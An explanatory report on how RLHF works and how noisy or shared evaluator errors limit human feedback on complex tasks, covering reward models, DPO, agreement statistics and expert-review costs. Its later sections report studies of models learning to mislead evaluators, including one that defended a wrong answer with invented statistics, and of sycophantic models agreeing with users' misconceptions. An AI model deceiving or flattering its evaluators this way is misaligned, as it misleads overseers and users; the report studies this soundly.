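# Noisy human feedback on complex tasks as a limit on RLHF

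## How human comparisons train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' outputs. People compare outputs and record which is better, and a second model learns to predict those choices. The original model then learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and video games. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with it, and developers still use it in 2026 alongside newer methods.

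RLHF depends on the quality of human judgments. Most people can quickly tell which of two short answers is clearer. When comparing two long programs or legal analyses, the same person may take hours, choose differently on another day, or make the same mistake as everyone else. How much these problems harm the model depends on how training uses the choices.

In this report, an evaluator is a person who judges model outputs, also called an annotator, labeller or rater. A label is one recorded judgment, usually of which of two responses is better. Elicitation is the procedure that produces a label: the question, the material shown, the time allowed, the tools and the choice of evaluator. The policy is the model being trained.

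### Why people compare outputs

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy so that it earns more reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most useful tasks have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A programmer would have to write a formula that turns the robot's sensor readings into a high number when the egg is well scrambled and a low one otherwise. A simple approximation often leads to behaviour that maximizes the formula without doing what people wanted. Demonstrating the task doesn't help when the robot's body is very unlike a human one. But people can often recognize good behaviour even when they can't specify or perform it.

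So the researchers asked evaluators only to recognise the better of two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. With 700 comparisons per task, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the true reward across a set of simulated robotics tasks. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which it was unclear how to write a reward by hand, using 900 comparisons they made themselves in less than an hour.

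They chose comparisons over scores because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. The same reasoning applies to text, where choosing between two answers is usually easier than writing an ideal one.

Judging every output would still take people far too long, since this kind of training can require thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a reward model, which learns from the labels to score outputs, and used its scores as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model generalized from that feedback to the rest.

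*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made this the standard method for language models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked alternative responses to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model. The final stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. Evaluators preferred the answers of the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

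### From a label to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another gave Cyril Ramaphosa's name, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a recent source. The evaluator preferred the second answer.

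The training data from this episode contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not the reason for the choice. The evaluator may have known who the president was, or may have liked the fuller answer or its cautious tone. Some interfaces also record how strongly the evaluator prefers one response, for example on an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary signal before training the reward model. Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model is usually a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response.

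The Bradley–Terry model connects these numbers to the labels. If responses A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that an evaluator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose A has a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the chance of preferring A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every reward would change no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

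To fit the reward model, developers minimize the following loss, averaged over all labels, where $r_w$ is the reward of the preferred response and $r_l$ that of the rejected one:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

In one example, 100 evaluators judge the same pair and 73 choose A. If the reward model scores A 1 point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 for each A label and 1.31 for each B label, an average of 0.58. A gap of 2 lowers the loss on the 73 A labels to 0.13 but raises it on the 27 B labels to 2.13, so the average rises to 0.67. With no gap, the average is 0.69. The best fit is a gap of almost exactly 1. If 88 evaluators had chosen A, the best fit would be a gap of about 2.

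The size of a reward gap is therefore an estimate of how often people disagree, since nothing else in the data determines it. Real datasets rarely have a hundred labels for one pair, so the reward model has to combine labels from similar prompts and responses to estimate the rate of disagreement.

Ouyang and colleagues gathered labels faster by showing an evaluator between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers also trained reward models on labels from four fifths of the evaluators and used the models to predict the choices of the rest. The models predicted these choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the evaluators whose labels were used in training. The reward models had mostly learned preferences that the evaluators shared, though all the evaluators were contractors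 who had passed the same screening test.

### From a reward to a policy

In the last stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update. Left alone, this process can carry the policy towards responses that score well only because of flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The policy $\pi$ maximizes

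$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model at the start of this stage, and $\tau$ the strength of the penalty.

This objective has an exact solution. The ideal policy takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r/\tau}$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often, and A's reward is higher by 1. With $\tau = 1$, the new policy writes A 73 times for every 27 times it writes B, the same proportions as in the evaluators' choices. With $\tau = 0.5$ the split is 88 to 12, and with $\tau = 0.1$ the odds are about 22,000 to 1. With a weak penalty, the policy therefore writes A almost every time, even though about a quarter of evaluators preferred B. The same happens when A's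 higher reward comes from a mistake, so training can raise the learned reward while true quality stalls or falls (overoptimization).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Since the ideal policy depends on the reward in a known way, the relation also runs backwards: the reward of a response equals $\tau \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to one prompt are compared. Substituting the result into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

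$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Developers can minimize this loss directly on the labels. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. DPO is much simpler to run, but Lambert judges that it performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons. It doesn't fix the problem of bad labels, because it makes the same assumptions about where labels come from.

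Best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. In a variant called rejection sampling, developers fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring responses. Both methods depend on the reward model as heavily as PPO does, because if a scoring error puts the wrong response on top, that response is shown to the user or used for training.

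### Where human comparisons fit in 2026

In 2022, RLHF was the central step in the training recipe. By 2026 it had become one part of post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on a large body of text. Lambert divides post-training into fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning with RLHF and similar methods, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Most of the innovation and a growing share of the computing power now go to the checkable tasks. Preference tuning mainly improves style and qualities that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability.

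Language models now supply many of the preference labels, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. No open model has come with its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Developers still spend heavily on human preference data. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with data delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks, as a small one. Developers also pay people to write prompts and to work on tasks at the edge of what models can do.

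A limit on the accuracy of human comparisons therefore doesn't necessarily limit everything a model can learn. It matters most on tasks where no program can check the result and someone has to judge whether the work is good.

### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

The formula gives each response one reward that is the same for every evaluator and occasion. Liu and colleagues call this homogeneous feedback and note that real evaluators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. A single reward per response also means that differences in reward add up. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, then A's must be 2 higher than C's, and the formula predicts that 88% of evaluators will prefer A to C. It does not fit people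 who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or people who have no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels on questions of value come from people with no settled preference.

Fitting the model also treats each label as independent evidence. If ten evaluators make unrelated mistakes, those mistakes partly cancel out, but if all ten are fooled by the same confident error, their labels count as ten separate pieces of evidence in its favor. Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Because half of the random answers are right by luck, even an enormous reward gap then predicts only 95% agreement. This correction does not account for mistakes that all favor the same response.

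The third assumption is that evaluators can see what matters. In some of the robotics tasks, the standard reward included a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at the robot's joints, which are not visible in a video. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because they thought a reward containing it would represent human preferences poorly. That was sensible in an experiment, but an engineer with a real robot would still care about worn-out joints and could not convey this by labeling more of those clips. Ouyang and colleagues had a similar problem with text. They stopped asking evaluators whether an output was potentially harmful because answering required too much speculation about how someone would use the text.

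### What makes a task complex

A complex task is one whose output an evaluator cannot reliably check with the time and knowledge available. A two-sentence summary of a news article is easy to judge, because an evaluator can read the article and the summary in a few minutes and see nearly everything that makes the summary good or bad. A software change that spans a dozen files is harder to judge, because its soundness depends on code elsewhere in the program, on rare inputs, and on what later programmers will need to change. An evaluator can check only some of this by running the program. A consultant's report on whether a firm should enter a new market rests on figures the evaluator would have to trace and assumptions only a specialist would question, and the advice may take years to prove right or wrong.

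Complexity in this sense depends as much on who evaluates the work, and how much time they have, as on the work itself. The same software change may be complex for a contractor with ten minutes to review it and manageable for the programmer who maintains the code. Length alone does not make a task complex. A lay evaluator may be unable to judge a single sentence about a drug interaction, while a program can quickly check that a list of a million names is sorted.

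The early experiments asked for comparisons that were relatively easy to make. Evaluators watched clips of a second or two, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that even these were confusing to judge in the game Q*bert, which may explain why their agent never got past the first level on human feedback. Language models now produce work that is much harder to judge. Lambert describes the coding agent, a model that writes and runs software over many steps, as a key product of the latest generation of models, so models now routinely produce whole software changes.

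Liu and colleagues describe extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that multiply the reward gap by a number $\beta$ for the evaluator's reliability, so the probability of preferring A becomes $\sigma(\beta(r_A - r_B))$. If the true gap between two software changes is 2, a careful reviewer with $\beta = 1$ picks the better one 88% of the time. A hurried reviewer with $\beta = 0.5$ picks it 73% of the time, the same rate as a careful reviewer when the true gap is 1. A reward model that omits $\beta$ therefore can't distinguish a small difference in quality from a large one that was hard to see.

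## Random error and what averaging removes

Random error is independent between evaluators or between occasions. If one evaluator loses concentration, misreads a clause or guesses, the next is no more likely than usual to make the same mistake. These errors tend to cancel when a developer combines several judgments of the same pair of responses.

Evaluators can't check everything in a long piece of work, so they check different things, which adds a source of randomness that short answers mostly lack. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared peer reviews by different scientists of the same papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. About 44% of one reviewer's criticisms concerned a part of the paper that another reviewer had also criticized, but only 26% had the same substance. Two readers who notice different things can reach different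 verdicts even if neither misjudged anything they looked at.

### Measures of agreement

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two evaluators give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it depends on how common each label is. If two evaluators each mark 90% of items as acceptable, and each picks those items at random, they will still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

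$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each evaluator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance.

The two measures can differ sharply. Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers. For 27 of the papers, two scientists independently assessed the same criticisms. They recorded whether each was correct, how significant it was, and whether it came with enough evidence.

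| Question | Criticisms | Agreement rate | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is the evidence sufficient? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The two scientists' labels had an agreement rate of 85.8% but a kappa of only 0.28, because most of that agreement could have arisen by chance. Both scientists rated most criticisms correct (between 83% and 94%, depending on who had written them), so chance alone would have produced agreement of about 80%, based on the published figures. If the two scientists rejected criticisms equally often, each rejected about 11 in every 100, but only about four of those were the same. So when one scientist called a criticism wrong, the other agreed only slightly more than a third of the time.

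Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, shown in the last column, because its estimate of chance agreement stays low when one label dominates. For correctness, that estimate is about 20%, compared with 80% for kappa. Which measure is more useful depends on what the labels are for. AC1 is reasonable for describing how often two scientists agree. But a developer who wants a reward model to detect uncommon flaws needs evaluators to agree on which items have them, and these evaluators mostly did not.

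The low kappa therefore reflects how rarely the scientists confirmed each other's rejections, which the agreement rate doesn't show. The scientists agreed on the correctness of human-written criticisms 84.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.12, and of AI-written criticisms 87.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.47. By the same reconstruction, a second scientist confirmed about a fifth of the rejections of human criticisms and about half of the rejections of AI criticisms.

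Kappa can fall below zero even when reviewers agree most of the time. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), expert reviewers agreed 74% of the time on whether an answer was free of hallucinations, but Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two evaluators, was negative. Few answers had received two reviews, so the exact value is unreliable.

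Numerical scores need a different measure. The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}.$$

In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts scored 75 add-on skills for AI agents that do medical research. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.30, so about 70% of the variation came from disagreement between the experts. Their scores for the same skill differed by 13.8 points on average, and in one case by more than 50.

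An ICC can be low because the items are alike, even when the evaluators are careful. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) reports an estimated ICC of −0.15 for two experts rating the overall quality of AI-written analyses. In a small sample, the estimate can be negative when the outputs differ little compared with the disagreement between evaluators. The two experts' ratings differed by 0.67 points on average, while the agents with added skills scored only 0.39 points higher than those without, so a single rating is a poor guide to a difference that small.

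### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement is not accuracy, but under simple assumptions one can be worked out from the other. Suppose that two evaluators each pick the better response with probability $p$, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $a$ is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

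The equation also has a solution below one half, which would describe evaluators who usually pick the worse response. With agreement of 71%, $2a - 1$ is 0.42, its square root is about 0.65, and $p$ is about 0.82. With agreement of 63%, $p$ is about 0.76.

If three evaluators are each independently right with probability $p$, their majority vote is right when all three or exactly two of them are right, which has probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$. The same reasoning extends to five evaluators.

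| Agreement rate | Accuracy of one evaluator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 76% | 85% | 90% |
| 71% | 82% | 92% | 96% |
| 77% | 87% | 95% | 98% |

On these figures, developers can reduce random error by paying more evaluators to label each item. Even when evaluators disagree more than a third of the time, the majority vote of three is 85% accurate.

The calculation assumes that one response really is better, that evaluators must choose one, that they are equally skilled, and that every pair is equally hard. The last assumption is the least realistic. Suppose half the pairs are so easy that everyone gets them right, and the other half are so hard that everyone guesses. Evaluators then agree on 75% of pairs. The formula gives an accuracy of 85%, rising to 94% with three votes. Their true accuracy is 75%, and voting doesn't improve it, because the majority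 is still right only half the time on the hard pairs. Variation in difficulty always makes the formula overestimate accuracy. Correlated mistakes do too, because two evaluators who make the same error count as agreeing.

Averaging similarly makes scores more reliable. If a single rating has an ICC of $r$, the average of $k$ independent ratings has a reliability of $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$. An ICC of 0.30, as in *MedSkillAudit*, rises to 0.56 with three experts and passes 0.80 only with ten.

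Comparisons between people and AI judges are easy to misread when the people's ratings have been averaged. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated managerial advice, and the rankings of any two experts had an average correlation of only 0.158. An AI judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.715 with the average of all 16 experts. Averaging had already removed much of the experts' random error, so the gap between these two figures exaggerates the judge's advantage over a single expert. Given how weakly the experts' rankings correlated, a typical expert's ratings should have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The judge still did better than that, but nearly all the advice scored close to the maximum, so there was little difference to rank.

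Some projects use adjudication instead of a vote. In *Trace2Eval* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, a third annotator reviews the work along with two evaluators' scores and reasoning, then assigns the final grade. The voting formula doesn't apply here, because the third judgment depends on the first two. An adjudicator may follow up on a flaw that only one evaluator noticed, whereas a majority vote would discard it.

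### Agreement on ordinary comparisons

The best-known agreement rates for RLHF data are from 2022 and involve models that are now obsolete. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers talked to one of Anthropic's models and chose the more helpful of its replies or, when they were trying to provoke harmful answers, the more harmful one. Anthropic selected crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their writing and conversations, and did not screen them for agreement. Average agreement between its researchers and the crowdworkers was later found to be only about 63%.

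Their accuracy is 76%, according to the table above, if both sides of that comparison were equally skilled. The agreement rate would be the same if more careful judges, such as the company's own researchers, were right 90% of the time and crowdworkers 66% of the time. Telling these cases apart requires independent evidence of who is right.

Ouyang and colleagues found higher agreement among the screened contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT. Those who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and those in a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues compared these rates with the 73% agreement among researchers in earlier work on summaries. In *HREF* (2024), four annotators judged each pair of responses to an instruction. Each annotator's agreement with the others averaged 67% overall, but varied by type of task, from 59.5% to 74.3% across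 11 types.

### What an hour of expert judgment buys

Most of these evaluators judged replies of a few paragraphs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, asked evaluators to judge whole pieces of professional work, including legal documents, spreadsheets, slide decks and engineering designs. Its tasks are based on real work by professionals in 44 occupations and take an expert seven hours on average.

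For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, professionals in the relevant occupation received the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more unlabeled deliverables, one of which was a human expert's. Each model produced three deliverables per task and three experts graded each one, giving nine comparisons per task for every model. A comparison took over an hour on average.

The experts agreed 70.8% of the time, with partial credit for ties. A grade is 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two grades, so a tie and a win count as half agreement. The 82% accuracy inferred from this rate is therefore only approximate.

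The figure also combines easy and hard comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models, because their work was easier to tell apart from the human's and rarely won. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Ignoring ties, two experts who each picked GPT-4o at random 12.5% of the time would agree 78% of the time, which is above the benchmark's average of 71%. Developers collecting comparisons for RLHF often ask evaluators to choose between two responses from the same model. These responses are likely to be closer in quality than GPT-4o's work was to a professional's, so agreement on them may well be below 71%.

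In a follow-up, other experts reviewed GPT-5 work that had lost to the human version. In 23% of their ratings, they judged the model's work to be better.

Collecting 10,000 comparisons of this kind, each judged by three experts, would require 30,000 judgments. At one hour each, they would take 30,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work by one person. This estimate is probably too low, because an expert grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average. At that rate, the total is 54,500 hours, or about 26 years. The contractors who compared short video clips for Christiano and colleagues could have given 30,000 answers in roughly 25 to 42 hours.

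Patwardhan and colleagues value a first review at $86, using median wages for each occupation. At that rate, the whole dataset would cost about $2.6 million, or roughly five of the contracts Lambert calls small. A large developer could afford that, although experienced professionals usually charge more than the median wage. Finding enough of them may be harder than paying them. The developer could instead spend the same money on single judgments of 30,000 different pairs and rely on the reward model to average across similar ones.

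OpenAI built an automated grader to avoid much of this expense. It uses GPT-5 to compare deliverables and agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. The gap in accuracy is probably larger. If the experts are right 82% of the time and the grader's errors are independent of theirs, the grader is right about 74% of the time. The grader also agreed less with the experts on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that language models favor their own output. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably, for example because they needed internet access or software in a language other than Python. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts as the main method.

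### Whether agreement falls with complexity

Agreement was 73% when OpenAI's contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT and 71% when professionals judged GDPval deliverables. These rates can't isolate the effect of complexity, because the professionals had relevant training, took over an hour, and were often comparing a weak model's work with an expert's. Any of these differences could have offset the greater difficulty of judging the GDPval work.

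Other results from 2026 vary widely. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) reports kappas between 0.45 and 0.64 for experts who rated people's conflict resolution and project management in long conversations. The experts had already gone through several rounds of training to make their ratings consistent. In *MedSkillAudit*, two experts placed a skill in the same category 37% of the time and within one category of each other 75% of the time.

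At the other extreme, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) found almost no disagreement about work that was at least as involved. They used *MKA*, a Google DeepMind benchmark in which AI agents produce reports, spreadsheets and presentations from material such as blueprints, medical scans and maps. Three experts independently checked 50 deliverables against written criteria and recorded a pass or fail for each. They agreed 99.8% of the time, by the same formula as in GDPval. About 30% of the verdicts were fails and chance agreement was only 58%, so skewed labels can't explain the result.

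Singh and colleagues attribute the near-perfect agreement between experts to the criteria, which cover facts such as whether a computed value falls within a stated tolerance. They had also limited the test to the more heavily weighted criteria. Experts who judge which of two reports is better must decide what matters and how much, but in MKA the person who wrote the criteria had already decided this. The agreement shows that experts can check the same facts consistently, but it doesn't show that a report meeting the criteria is good.

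A better test of complexity has the same people answer easier and harder questions about the same documents. In *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences*, Rovera, Burlacu and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to identify the method each of 24 papers used to establish cause and effect. For the 12 papers that used one of the methods under study, the experts also assessed how well the researchers had applied it. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.93 for identifying the method and 0.75 for assessing it. The two samples were not identical, but the length of the papers is unlikely to explain the drop.

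Kim and colleagues' study of scientists allows a similar comparison, but the result is less clear. The scientists' agreement fell from 86% on whether a criticism was correct to 60% on whether it was significant, and AC1 also fell, but kappa rose slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31. Part of the fall in agreement comes from the significance question having three possible answers instead of two, which gives people more ways to differ.

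Low agreement on complex work also long predates language models. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) cites an analysis of 48 studies of journal peer review, with an average ICC of 0.34 and an average kappa of 0.17. The machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. Kim and colleagues report that the committees reached different decisions on 26% of these papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. Because most papers are rejected, this meant that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted. These were group decisions, so averaging should already have removed some of the individual reviewers' random error.

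The evidence suggests that agreement falls when people have to combine many considerations into one judgment of quality. Length alone seems to matter less, since experts can agree almost perfectly about narrow facts in a long document. None of these studies kept the difference in quality constant while making the work harder to judge, so they don't isolate the effect of complexity.

### Why some disagreement is useful

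Removing all random error would also remove information, because the reward model learns the size of a reward gap from how often evaluators disagree. If every evaluator always chose the better response, small and large improvements would produce identical labels, and the reward model could learn which response was better but not by how much.

The size of the difference matters when a policy has to trade gains on some prompts against losses on others. Suppose a new writing style raises the reward by 0.1 on 90% of prompts and lowers it by 3 on the other 10%, which lowers the average reward by 0.21. Perfect evaluators would still prefer the new style on 90% of prompts. Evaluators who behave as the Bradley–Terry model predicts would choose it 52.5% of the time on the first group and 4.7% on the second, or about 48% overall. Because they are inconsistent on the close calls, they would choose the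 new style less than half the time, which correctly indicates that it is worse on average.

A developer who uses majority votes should therefore keep the individual votes as well. If the true reward gap is 1, a single evaluator prefers the better response 73% of the time, but a majority of three prefers it 82% of the time. A reward model trained only on the majority verdicts would estimate the gap at about 1.5. It would overestimate larger gaps by a greater proportion, estimating a gap of 3 at about 5.

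Disagreement is informative only if it depends on the real difference in quality. Evaluators who click at random on a tenth of all pairs add the same amount of noise everywhere, regardless of quality. On complex tasks, evaluators can also miss the real difference. Suppose one of two financial models contains a serious error that takes an hour to find, and every evaluator stops after ten minutes. If the models otherwise look equally good, the votes split about evenly and the reward model learns to score them about equally. A thousand more ten-minute votes would only make that wrong estimate more precise.

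## Errors that evaluators share

Shared errors push evaluators' judgments in the same direction, so averaging does not remove them. If every evaluator of a market report accepts the same false figure, their labels will agree, and the developer who collects the labels will see no sign of the error.

### High agreement with low accuracy

Suppose that on 30% of pairs, some misleading feature makes every evaluator choose the worse response. On the other 70%, each evaluator independently picks the better response 95% of the time. Two evaluators always agree on the misleading pairs, so their overall agreement rate is

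$$0.3 + 0.7\,(0.95^2 + 0.05^2) \approx 0.93.$$

Suppose 30% of pairs mislead every evaluator, and each evaluator is right on 95% of the rest. Each evaluator's overall accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.95, or about 67%. A majority vote of five is right on nearly all of the ordinary pairs and none of the misleading ones, so its accuracy is about 70%, and adding more evaluators cannot raise it above 70%.

A developer who had only the labels and assumed that errors were independent would wrongly infer from 93% agreement that each evaluator was right 97% of the time. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't reveal the problem either. If evaluators choose each side equally often, Cohen's kappa is 0.87, far higher than in most of the studies of complex work.

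Training can make the mistake worse. On the ordinary pairs, 95% of evaluators choose the better response, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.9. On the misleading pairs the labels are unanimous, so a larger gap always fits them better. The reward model would then be most confident where it is wrong. If the misleading feature is easy to recognize, such as an authoritative tone, the reward model can also learn to reward it on prompts no evaluator has seen.

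Numerical scores have the same problem. If $k$ evaluators score an item, the variance of the error in their average is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{shared}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{random}}}{k}.$$

Suppose the error that evaluators share and the error specific to each evaluator both have a standard deviation of 10 points. Averaging scores from five evaluators instead of using one reduces the typical error from 14 points to 11, but adding more evaluators never reduces it below 10.

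A developer needs gold labels to detect shared error, and these come from tests, a known answer or much more careful review. Even a modest sample of them lets the developer compare how often evaluators agree with how often they are right. If evaluators judge independently and are at least as likely to be right as wrong on every pair, they can't agree with one another more often than they are right. Agreement of 93% with an accuracy of 67% therefore means that there are some pairs that most evaluators get wrong.

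*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) allows a similar check. Students judged whether AI-written programs were correct. The correlation between two students' verdicts was 0.63, but the correlation between a student's verdict and the result of a full set of tests was only 0.49. If the students' errors had been independent, the correlation between their verdicts would have been about 0.24 (0.49 squared). Guessing on the hardest programs could raise that figure, but only to about 0.49 if approvals and rejections were equally common. The observed correlation of 0.63 suggests that some programs misled most of the students who checked them.

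### Why evaluators make the same mistakes

Evaluators with the same deadline tend to skip the same checks. In another part of their study, Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (about 3,700 words), which most people would need around 15 minutes to read in full. The evaluators used the full three minutes and still misjudged more than 40% of the answers, even before RLHF had changed the model. The gold labels came from panels of three to five people with no time limit. Pooling several judgments may explain some of the difference, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of time.

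People with similar training also tend to have similar blind spots. In a pilot study for the programming task, the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. A program that works on small inputs and fails on large ones would pass all their tests. Adding more students with the same habits would not help much, but one experienced tester with different habits might find the fault. Wen and colleagues did not vary their evaluators' expertise, so they couldn't measure how much more expertise would help.

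Sometimes no evaluator has the evidence needed to judge an answer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT searching the web. A user can give the answer a thumbs-up without seeing the pages the model read. If the model ignored a page that contradicts its answer, even an expert with extra time would not discover this without repeating the search.

When people can't check the substance of an answer, they rely on features that usually accompany good work. This is often sensible, since a longer answer may cover more and a person who sounds sure often knows the subject. The shortcut fails when a policy can produce these features without the quality, and RLHF rewards the policy for doing so.

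### Length, confidence and flattery

The early evidence on length comes from models that are now obsolete. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of ChatGPT with Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, as evidence that people approve flawed answers when they are wordy. They also describe an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained a model using a reward model learned from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of similar sites, and the trained model wrote long answers of lower quality. This result is more directly relevant to RLHF because it concerns what the policy learned to write as well as what readers liked.

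Wen and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which people approved flawed answers written in an assertive style. In a related case from their own experiment, a model trained with RLHF defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The case doesn't separate the effect of a confident tone from that of false evidence, but an evaluator with three minutes has little chance of checking whether the confidence is warranted or the evidence is true.

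Flattery includes agreeing with a user's mistake as well as praising the user. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compares a more and a less sycophantic model on questions that contain a misconception. It reports that the more sycophantic model gave the more validating answer in 90% of trials but the more accurate one in only 23%, while the less sycophantic model was more accurate in 68%. A human annotator who checked a sample favored the less sycophantic model on accuracy by 83% to 7%.

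That annotator was asked specifically about accuracy. An evaluator asked only which answer is better may also consider how pleasant each one is, and an evaluator who holds the misconception will find it harder to spot the error. On open-ended questions, the difference in validation between the two models was small enough to be due to chance. Flattery therefore seems most likely to mislead evaluators who already hold a false belief.

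More recent models don't all become more sycophantic during post-training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares scores before and after post-training for the OLMo-3 family. On one version of the measure, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.39 to 0.50 in its instruction-following form and 0.68 in its reasoning form. The 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.35 to 0.29 in its instruction-following form and 0.33 in its reasoning form. Post-training includes much more than human comparisons, so we can't tell from these scores what evaluators contributed.

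### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

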